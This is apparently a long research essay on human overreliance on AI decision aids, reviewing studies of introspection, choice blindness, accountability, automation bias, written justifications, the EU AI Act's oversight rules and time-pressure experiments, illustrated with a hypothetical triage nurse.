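According to the usual argument for written reasons, people must work out what a decision is based on before they can explain it. Writing the explanation is then supposed to expose its gaps, as students often discover what they don't understand when a teacher asks them to explain it. People who can't find a good reason will notice and reconsider. The argument also assumes that the considerations people can put into words are the ones that should decide the matter. Experiments done long before modern AI cast doubt on several of these steps.

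Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause of what they did, much as an observer would. Their answer is right if the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

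Another study more closely resembles seeing an AI's answer before deciding. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, some of them after learning what one participant had done. That information strongly influenced some guesses and didn't affect others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. If people judge the influence of AI advice equally badly, a nurse could sincerely write that she reached her own conclusion when the AI's score had largely determined it.

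Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their studies do not show how often this happens in general. Critics also objected that they had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that people did have access to them. A commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) calls it unsound to draw conclusions about ordinary moral decisions from the reasons people invent in hard or marginal cases. The choice between identical stockings is a marginal case because people had no good reason to prefer one pair.

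Nisbett and Wilson's account implies that people can sometimes report accurately that they followed an AI, because an answer on the screen is a noticeable and plausible influence. But a form that requires other grounds, as the medical ethicist cited by Sánchez recommends, may not let them say so. A clinician who simply trusted the system then has to come up with another reason.

A better reply to Nisbett and Wilson is that a justification doesn't have to describe what caused a decision. The nurse may misreport her own thinking if asked why she accepted a score, but she can say what supports the score by citing facts about the patient. If she writes that his medicines list contains nothing that slows the heart, that statement is true or false whatever led her to accept the score. Their findings are therefore a strong objection to treating written reasons as a record of how people decided,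 but a weaker one to requiring written reasons to make people look for evidence.

### Choice blindness

People don't always notice when they are defending a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them to point to the more attractive face. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

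Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including the swaps they reported in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They were more likely to notice a swap when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still noticed no more than 27% at once, even when the faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

The reasons people gave for a swapped face were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for a face they had really chosen. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped face had, so it could not have influenced their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, so their explanations evidently still drew partly on that choice. One person, for example, mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

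Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out that people noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. The same laboratory found a similar effect with jams and teas. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched the product people had chosen before they tasted or smelled it again and explained their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to choices involving money.

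In the experiments with faces, jams and teas, people stated preferences, which had no correct answer, and gave reasons only after choosing. A nurse who accepts a triage score, by contrast, can compare it with the patient in front of her. The experiments still suggest that she may accept a score at a glance and then easily write a convincing reason for it, without realising that she had no good reason to accept it.

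The students who judged the AI's suggestions had an advantage over the people holding the wrong photograph because they wrote their reasons before submitting their decisions, while the suggestion was still on the screen. Even inventing a reason to defend a quick acceptance could lead a student to reread the text, where they might see the flaw and change their mind.

### When giving reasons makes judgements worse

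Writing reasons can also make a judgement worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each. Before rating, half wrote why they liked or disliked each jam. The others wrote why they had chosen their university subject, so both groups wrote something. This resembles the comparison Tao and colleagues recommend.

Students who gave reasons for their opinions of the jams agreed less with trained experts than students who wrote about their university subject did. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every feature of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

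Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to features that are poor guides to quality. Someone may not know why one jam tastes better but can easily say that it is chunky, and then gives chunkiness too much weight. Considering every feature instead makes people's judgements more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks question this interpretation in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, which suggests they had some awareness of what they based the ratings on, although they may just have been trying to look consistent. They may also have lacked the vocabulary to describe taste. Most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to rely on memory. In an early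 version of the experiment, five people gave their reasons immediately after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts. Five people are too few to support a conclusion, but the result suggests that people should write their reasons while the evidence is in front of them.

It is also unclear whether the ratings got worse, because liking a jam that experts dislike is not a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that opinions formed by thinking about reasons might be better informed, though they argue that the change can do harm. Expert opinion is a better standard for choosing courses, so the second experiment is stronger evidence on whether judgments got worse.

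Wilson and Schooler claimed only that unexamined choices are sometimes better, though their jam experiment has become a popular argument for trusting the unconscious mind. Evidence for that broader idea has weakened. Early experiments found that people chose better between complicated options, such as cars with ten or more features, after a distraction than after careful thought, but Newell and Shanks report that a later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage.

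The table shows how far the tasks in these experiments resemble a decision about an AI output.

| Task | Standard for a good answer | When people gave reasons | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing stockings | None, because all were identical | After choosing | Nobody mentioned the influence of position |
| Choosing faces | Personal preference | After choosing | People defended faces they had rejected |
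| Rating jams | Experts' ratings | Before rating | Less agreement with experts |
| Judging AI writing suggestions | Planted flaws | With each decision | Fewer flawed suggestions accepted, with no fall for sound ones |

Only the last task has an error that people can find by reading. Reviewing AI-written code or a contract summary is similar, and written reasons are most likely to help there. A radiologist who senses that a shadow looks wrong, or a nurse who recognises, without knowing how, that a patient is very ill, is more like the students tasting jam. If the nurse has to justify overriding the AI, she may give too much weight to a normal pulse, which is easy to put into words, and too little to the patient's appearance.

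### Reasons that come from the AI

People in the older experiments had to come up with their own reasons, but many AI systems supply an explanation with the output, which the user can repeat instead. Tao and colleagues found seven reasons for accepting the unsuitable structure in which students repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion, such as better flow or readability, without considering whether the structure suited a proposal.

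A person can also ask a chatbot to write the justification. Many of the students would have found this natural, since 59 of the 129 who made separate decisions said they had used AI while drafting their proposals. In the cost-benefit rule, using a chatbot brings t, the effort of giving a token reason, close to zero. It also makes a long, well-written reason much weaker evidence of effort. A chatbot's ability to defend a decision doesn't show that the decision is sound either, since ChatGPT could argue for either verdict on Haduong and Smith's hotel reviews.

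AI help with the wording isn't always a problem. A nurse who has examined a patient might dictate what she found and have software turn it into a sentence, which makes an honest reason easier to write too. The important thing is that the reason contains something she learned by checking, so a form could ask for one piece of evidence that doesn't appear in the AI's explanation. Tao and colleagues similarly recommend prompts that ask students which aspects of a suggestion to evaluate, which criteria to use and what evidence to look for before accepting it.

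### Two reasons for accepting the same score

Suppose another 60-year-old man comes to the emergency department feeling tired. The AI gives him a triage score of 4 and explains that his pulse, blood pressure and temperature are normal. Two nurses might accept the score with different reasons:

- "His vital signs are all normal, so he can safely wait."
- "Nothing on his medicines list slows the heart, and he walked in from the car park without getting breathless."

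The first reason restates the AI's explanation, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the nurse looked at the patient. She could have written it from the screen alone, or she may have examined him carefully and then written the shortest reason the form would accept.

The second reason mentions two things that the AI's explanation did not. The reviewer can check the first against the medicines list, and the hospital's records may show whether the nurse opened that list before or after she accepted the score. The walk from the car park is harder to confirm. Even if both statements are true, they may not have persuaded her, since she could have trusted the AI and looked for support afterwards.

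The reviewer can't tell from either reason whether 4 was the right score. The second nurse ruled out one way a normal pulse can mislead, but the man could still have a serious illness that neither his medicines nor his walk would reveal.

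## Answering to someone for the decision

The two nurses who accepted a score of 4 might have examined the man more carefully if they had expected a senior doctor to question them at the end of the shift. Accountability is the expectation of having to defend a decision to someone else. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation set out in advance. A nurse is responsible for triage because it is part of her job, but she is accountable for a particular score only if she expects someone to ask about it.

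Accountability comes in several kinds. A nurse who answers for the process has to explain how she reached her decision, including what she looked at and what she ruled out. If she answers for the outcome, she is judged by how the patient fared. She could examine a man thoroughly, accept a score of 4 and still see him collapse in the waiting room, or accept it at a glance and, by luck, see him come to no harm. It also matters whether she learns before or after deciding that she will have to answer for the score, and whether she knows what her questioner thinks.

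### When accountability makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and question their own judgement if they learn about the accountability before they form an opinion, and if the person they will answer to:

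- holds views that they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares more about how they decided than about the result
- knows the subject reasonably well
- has a legitimate reason to ask

If a nurse doesn't know what her questioner thinks, she can't prepare by agreeing with him. She has to anticipate objections from several sides, which is similar to considering the opposite. Wilkins describes early experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who were held accountable gave less weight to the first information they received. Accountability could therefore help a nurse who sees the AI's score first.

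If she does know her questioner's view, the easiest defence is to agree with it. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's theory, explains that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with staff from several advertising agencies, rather than the usual student samples, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

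A nurse has a reason to accept the AI's scores if their manager praises it, and to change them if their manager distrusts it. Neither reason depends on whether a particular score is right, so this kind of accountability changes how many outputs people accept without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

People who learn only after making a decision that they must answer for it tend to defend it. A nurse who has already committed to a decision, for example, will mostly find better arguments for it when she thinks harder.

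More effort does not always produce better judgements. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountable people sometimes gave irrelevant details more weight, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had. Accountability also cannot give people knowledge they lack. Hall (2015), a review of accountability in organisations, lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

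Wilkins doubts that the ideal audience is common at work, because most people know their managers. A hospital could come closer to that audience by drawing the reviewer at random from several senior nurses and doctors. If the reviewer also judged the case before learning the AI's score or what happened to the patient, the nurse would have less to gain from guessing which answer the reviewer wanted.

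### Errors in simulated flight

Researchers first studied accountability for automated advice in aviation. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automated aid failed to report, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. "Overreliance" usually refers to commission errors.

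*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how common both errors were in an experiment with no accountability condition. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

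Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in it is not an obvious explanation. They had an infallible instrument on the same screen but often didn't use it, perhaps because the joystick task needed constant attention. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

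Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce omission and commission errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of both than students who were not held accountable. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to not taking other information into account and partly to believing that the aid's judgement was superior. Accountability seems best suited to reducing the lapses and the missed information, since a person who sincerely believes the aid's judgement is superior can give that as their reason to an interviewer.

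In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights in modern cockpits. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported the same association for both students and pilots.

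This association doesn't establish that feeling accountable made the pilots check more. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots also answer to passengers, airlines and regulators every day, so a researcher's announcement may add little to their sense of accountability. If so, a new reporting duty would help people most if they don't already expect to justify their decisions. Radiologists or nurses may be more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

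Two smaller experiments add some support. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Wilkins asked 40 people to play a simulation alongside an automated partner, with no authority figure in charge. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, all about resources shared or points scored. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the measure meant to capture accountability. The second group was also not a neutral comparison, because believing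 that nobody is collecting data may make people careless.

### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

The best evidence from real work comes from a trial without AI. Antibiotics don't help with colds and most other acute respiratory infections, but doctors often prescribe them. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to one or more of three measures or to none. Everyone received education about the prescribing guidelines. The measures ran for 18 months:

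- Suggested alternatives: the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the software asked a clinician who ordered an antibiotic to type a reason, which would appear in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show "no justification given". Cancelling the order removed the need for a reason.
- Peer comparison: a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

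The first two columns of the table show the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription when the guidelines advised against one. The third shows how much more that share fell than in the control practices.

| Practices | Start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
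| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control practices, so the measures may not have caused most of the fall in any group. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of accountable justification is 2.9 to 9.1 points. An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), found no significant effect. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, the pilot's odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. That interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, so the pilot does not contradict the main trial.

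Most of the benefit disappeared after the requirement ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the accountable-justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. (The starting figures differ slightly from the trial's final ones because the follow-up used a different statistical adjustment.) The justification group's advantage over the control group shrank by about 6.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The peer-comparison group's rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3% but remained significantly lower than the control group's.

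The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the software prompts stopped, and that comparison with peers may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. This fits the finding that pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with fewer errors, while an imposed demand for accountability was not. It also means that a hospital can't count on creating a lasting habit by requiring reasons for a few months.

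The requirement combined a reminder of the guidelines, the effort of typing a justification and the prospect of someone reading it, so the trial can't show which of these worked. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*, which covers software that advises clinicians, classifies the justification prompt as raising both effort and social influence. Clinicians may have thought harder about each patient, or they may have found it easier to cancel the order than to explain it. With antibiotics, the patient benefits in both cases. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials with children, found that measures with accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training, diagnostic tests or software alone.

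The trial counted only visits where the guidelines advised against an antibiotic, so every cancelled order was an improvement by definition. With AI triage scores, nobody can tell beforehand which ones the nurse should accept. A requirement that led nurses to abandon any choice they had to explain would improve some decisions and make others worse.

### When only one choice needs a reason

The antibiotic prompt required a reason only for prescribing. Hospitals often have a similar one-sided requirement for software advice, where a nurse can keep the AI's score with one click but has to explain changing it.

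The cost-benefit rule shows how this affects a nurse who has already checked and is still unsure. Let q be her estimate of the chance that the AI's score is wrong, and suppose that her own score would be right whenever the AI's is wrong. Keeping a wrong score or replacing a right one does the patient a harm of 100, but as in the earlier example she gives the patient's loss only a tenth of its true weight, so each error counts as 10 to her. The expected benefit of changing the score is:

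10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1)

If she doesn't have to explain her decision, she changes the score when q exceeds 0.5. If she must explain a change, and the explanation takes her 5 units of effort, she changes the score only when q exceeds 0.75. If she must instead explain keeping the score, the threshold drops to 0.25. If she must explain her decision whichever she chooses, the threshold returns to 0.5. Having to explain changes would hardly affect a nurse who gave the patient's loss its full weight, since it would raise her threshold only to 0.525.

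A higher threshold for overriding the AI would have helped the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, who rarely deferred to an AI that was more accurate than they were. Requiring a reason for only one choice makes sense when people mostly err in one direction and the designer knows which, as in the antibiotic trial. When nobody knows the direction, it is safer to require a reason for either choice, as Tao and colleagues did with students judging AI writing suggestions.

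Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, imposed a stronger version of this duty on call workers who handle reports of possible child abuse or neglect. These workers decide whether to send an investigator, with help from software that scores the risk, from 1 to 20, that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case instead, but not to follow the default.

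De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault that had made the software display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misjudged the risk, even where overriding it required approval. So requiring approval only for overrides does not necessarily stop people from rejecting wrong outputs. The workers had heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the faulty score. But every worker faced the same rules, so the study can't show whether they would have corrected more errors if they hadn't needed approval. Having to persuade a supervisor may have discouraged some justified overrides or filtered out poor ones.

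Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is a common example of the opposite. From 2014, software used an interview and personal data to place each person in one of three profiles, which determined what help the job centre could offer. Staff could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015).

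That figure does not show why staff rarely changed the profile. They may have lacked time, feared their supervisors, believed that the software was objective or sometimes agreed with it. The rate would also be low if changing the profile was burdensome, or if staff thought the system was good enough. To isolate the effect of the burden, an agency would have to remove it at some job centres and not at others, then check whether any additional changes were improvements.

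High override rates, such as those for drug warnings, are just as hard to interpret. Many prescribing systems ask doctors to give a reason for dismissing a warning but not for heeding it. Overrides can be common despite this extra step. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of the warnings they received. The researchers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate.

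Picking a token reason such as "will monitor patient" from a menu takes almost no effort, and doctors who receive many irrelevant warnings have cause to dismiss them. The antibiotic prompt may have been more effective because it asked for free text and told clinicians where the text would appear. No trial seems to have compared the two formats with AI advice, so this is a guess.

### What Article 14 requires

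The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. Article 14 is about design. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

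- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 does not require an overseer to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an output. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical characteristics. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work. Article 12 requires these systems to log who verified the match. An investigator could then find out whom to ask, but the log need not include their reasoning.

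Article 86 comes closer to a duty to explain. In many high-risk uses, people significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty falls on the organisation, whether or not its employee accepted the AI's output. Employers could still respond by collecting reasons from staff. If they did so only for overrides, they would create a one-sided duty that the law does not require.

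These obligations do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Act treats awareness of automation bias as part of oversight, but the experiments with doctors suggest that knowing about a bias does little to prevent it. The right to override will probably matter more, provided the overseer has the evidence and time to use it. Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the support they need, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

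### Blame without time to check

Suppose an emergency department sees 40 patients during an eight-hour shift, and a proper check of each AI score takes three minutes, or two hours in total. If the hospital gives the nurse only 30 seconds per score, she can properly check about one in six. If it also requires her to confirm that she has reviewed every score, she has to sign for checks she had no time to do. If a patient with a score of 4 then collapses, an investigator will first find her signature confirming that she reviewed the score.

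*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A duty to justify can make this worse, because it produces a document in which the nurse appears to have endorsed the score on her own judgement.

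Having to answer for the decision may also fail as a safeguard. Under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, someone whose views are unknown asks how the decision was made. After an accident, the nurse answers for the outcome to people who already know it was bad, and who may think the warning signs were more obvious than they were at the time. If she expects this, she will write what is easiest to defend. "The validated system scored him 4 and his vital signs were normal" protects her better than an honest note that she was uneasy but had five people waiting. An override that goes wrong is also harder to defend than an acceptance that does, because nobody else recommended it. Fear of blame can therefore push staff towards accepting outputs, even when the form requires a reason whether they accept or override.

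Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that short deadlines, productivity targets and hierarchies turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance, and that the workplace, not just individual bias, causes this. An earlier essay from the same outlet, *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, concludes that the executives and technologists who run a system and design its human review should bear the burden of accountability. They decide how many outputs each person reviews and can monitor the system's error rate.

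Holding only managers accountable would also have a drawback. In the flight experiments, students who had to answer for their own accuracy made fewer errors, and a nurse who knows that only her managers will answer for a decision has less reason to open the medicines list. It is better for each party to answer for what it controls. The nurse can answer for how she used her time, such as whether she first checked the patients who looked most ill, and the hospital can answer for how much time she had.

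This works only if the nurse can answer truthfully. The form could offer "accepted without checking" as an ordinary answer with no penalty, so that she doesn't have to invent a reason for a score she had no time to examine. Some nurses would overuse it. But if it appeared on 30 of the 40 scores in a shift, the hospital would learn that nobody was reviewing most of its AI's outputs, which it couldn't have learned from forms that gave a plausible reason for every score.

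## Whether required reasoning pays when time is short

When a nurse has time to check only a few of her 40 patients' scores, each minute she spends reasoning about one leaves less time for the others. Most experiments that ask people to decide before seeing the AI's output set no time limit, so they can't show whether this step is worth the time when time is short. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024).

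### Treating aliens against the clock

Participants played doctors who had to treat as many sick aliens as they could. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms, a set of rules and five medicines to choose from. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog led to low blood pressure. Under another, low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins were also correct, but tranquilizers treated more of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

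A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It named the intermediate symptom behind its choice, which made the recommendation easy to verify. Some participants saw this advice before deciding, some decided before seeing it, some had no AI and some got a random mix of the three. Swaroop and colleagues counted a choice as overreliance when it matched the AI's recommendation and wasn't the best medicine.

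Two timers created the pressure. One counted down the shift. The other showed the recommended time, which was 60 seconds for each alien plus 20 seconds to reconsider a first answer. It turned red when that time ran out, but participants could continue.

In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. People kept hurrying after the timers were turned off, which made it harder to compare timed and untimed shifts. The second experiment therefore gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute shift, either with or without timers. Each cell in the table shows the average score, the time per alien and the rate of overreliance.

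| Experiment | Advice first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| First, no timers | 0.74, 48 seconds, 51% | 0.75, 65 seconds, 37% |
| First, timers | 0.72, 39 seconds, 56% | 0.75, 56 seconds, 42% |
| Second, no timers | 0.77, 76 seconds, 41% | 0.79, 79 seconds, 36% |
| Second, timers | 0.74, 41 seconds, 59% | 0.76, 55 seconds, 44% |

In the second experiment, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the AI's advice first. Under the timers, people who decided before seeing the advice overrelied significantly less than that group but took significantly longer, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. People without AI scored 0.51 under the timers, much lower than either group.

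In the second experiment, the two procedures took about the same time without timers. With timers, deciding first took 14 seconds longer, probably because someone who sees a recommendation can save time by checking only that medicine, while someone who decides first still has to solve the puzzle.

The fall in overreliance should have raised the average score more than it did. Under the timers, people who decided first accepted 15 percentage points fewer of the recommendations that weren't the best. Those recommendations made up 40% of the total, so the drop affected about 6 puzzles in 100. Choosing the best medicine in each of those puzzles would have raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.06, but it rose by only 0.02. The gap is small enough to be chance, but some people may also have replaced one poor answer with another or rejected some of the best recommendations.

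Deciding first may help more on other tasks than it did on these puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar logic puzzles may make people think slowly whatever the procedure, which would leave little for cognitive forcing to add. The screen also showed everything needed for the answer, so participants didn't have to draw on experience or examine a patient.

### Time for the first answer and time for the second

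Deciding first has two phases, and a deadline can shorten either one. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for each phase separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, using spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks.

People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to make the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

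People who have to rush the comparison with the AI's answer mostly keep their own first answer. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse a minute to form her own triage score and five seconds to compare it with the AI's. This takes most of the time the full procedure would, and her score may protect the patient from a bad AI score, but she has little chance to correct her own mistakes. Extra time for the comparison helps only if she uses it to work out which score is better. Cao and colleagues found that extra time made people follow the AI more, which improves decisions only when the AI's answer is better than their first.

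*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for trauma care, concludes from the alien experiments that showing the recommendation first may balance accuracy and time better under pressure. That is a fair reading of those experiments, but no later one seems to have repeated the comparison. Rosbach and colleagues used a countdown with pathologists in 2026 but did not vary when the AI's estimate appeared. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same aliens and timers, had no group that decided first throughout.

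### How costly an error has to be

The averages from the first experiment with timers can illustrate when the extra seconds are worth spending. In 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, the two procedures would produce roughly these results:

- Advice first: 30.8 aliens at 39 seconds each, with 22.2 points won and 8.6 lost.
- Decide-first: 21.4 aliens at 56 seconds each, with 16.1 points won and 5.4 lost.

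Advice first wins by about six points if a poor answer merely fails to score. But a wrong medicine can also do damage. If each lost point costs a further k points, the two procedures are equally good when:

22.2 − 8.6k = 16.1 − 5.4k

This means deciding first is better when k is above about 1.9. The second experiment's averages, 0.74 in 41 seconds and 0.76 in 55 seconds, give a threshold of about 2.1.

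These thresholds are only illustrative. The score gives half credit for an inferior medicine, so a "lost point" may be one wrong prescription or two inferior ones. The difference of 0.03 between the scores is only about as large as its standard error. If the true difference is zero, people who decide first treat fewer aliens equally well, so no value of k makes deciding first better.

If k exceeds 3, deciding first loses more points than it gains, and the doctor would do better to leave the aliens untreated. Doctors in an emergency department rarely have that option, because patients who wait too long also come to harm. If each of the nine or so aliens that the slower procedure leaves untreated subtracts half a point, the threshold rises from 1.9 to about 3.3.

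Counting points per shift can also favor not thinking at all. Someone who copied every recommendation in five seconds would treat 240 aliens and win 168 points, far more than either group. Deciding first would beat this only if k were above about 2.3. Throughput is therefore a sensible measure only when the supply of cases is endless and mistakes do little harm. With a fixed list of patients and enough time to finish it, spending 17 extra seconds on each case doesn't keep anyone else from being treated. The averages then imply about nine and a half minutes of extra work per point gained, which a hospital might gladly spend to prevent a serious error but not a trivial one.

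### Requiring reasoning only for some outputs

Requiring deliberate reasoning only for the outputs most likely to be wrong takes less time and gives people fewer chances to overrule correct outputs. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 triage scores right and marks 150 scores as uncertain, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. At 17 extra seconds per score, deciding first on every score would add 4.7 hours, while deciding first on only the marked scores would add about 43 minutes.

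The odds are also better among the marked scores, of which 90 are right and 60 are wrong. In a two-option task, the threshold falls from nine, for a system that is right 90% of the time, to 1.5. But the requirement doesn't cover the other 40 errors, because the AI assigned them high confidence. They are mixed in with 810 correct scores, and a nurse who knows that the AI marks low-confidence cases has less reason than before to look for them.

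*Personalising AI assistance* tested a trigger of this kind, combined with information about each person. For the half of participants who overrelied more, the system showed its advice first when the AI was certain and withheld it when the AI was uncertain. In a second study, this policy made these participants more accurate than the alternatives did. The policies made little difference to the other half.

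The result supports selective reasoning less strongly than it appears to, because Swaroop and colleagues assumed that the AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. The AI therefore never made a confident error. The policy also protected people by hiding wrong advice, and if a system could identify all its wrong answers, people would have little need to reason about them. A real system's confidence is a less reliable sign of whether it is right, so a hospital should compare that confidence with actual errors before using it to decide when to require reasoning.

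Overreliance does seem consistent enough within a task to be used to choose who should decide before seeing the AI's advice. In the 2024 experiments, people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people who got the random mix under timers, deciding first raised overreliers' scores on hard puzzles from 0.55 to 0.70. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. People who overrelied less did about as well on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first as when they decided first, and they finished sooner.

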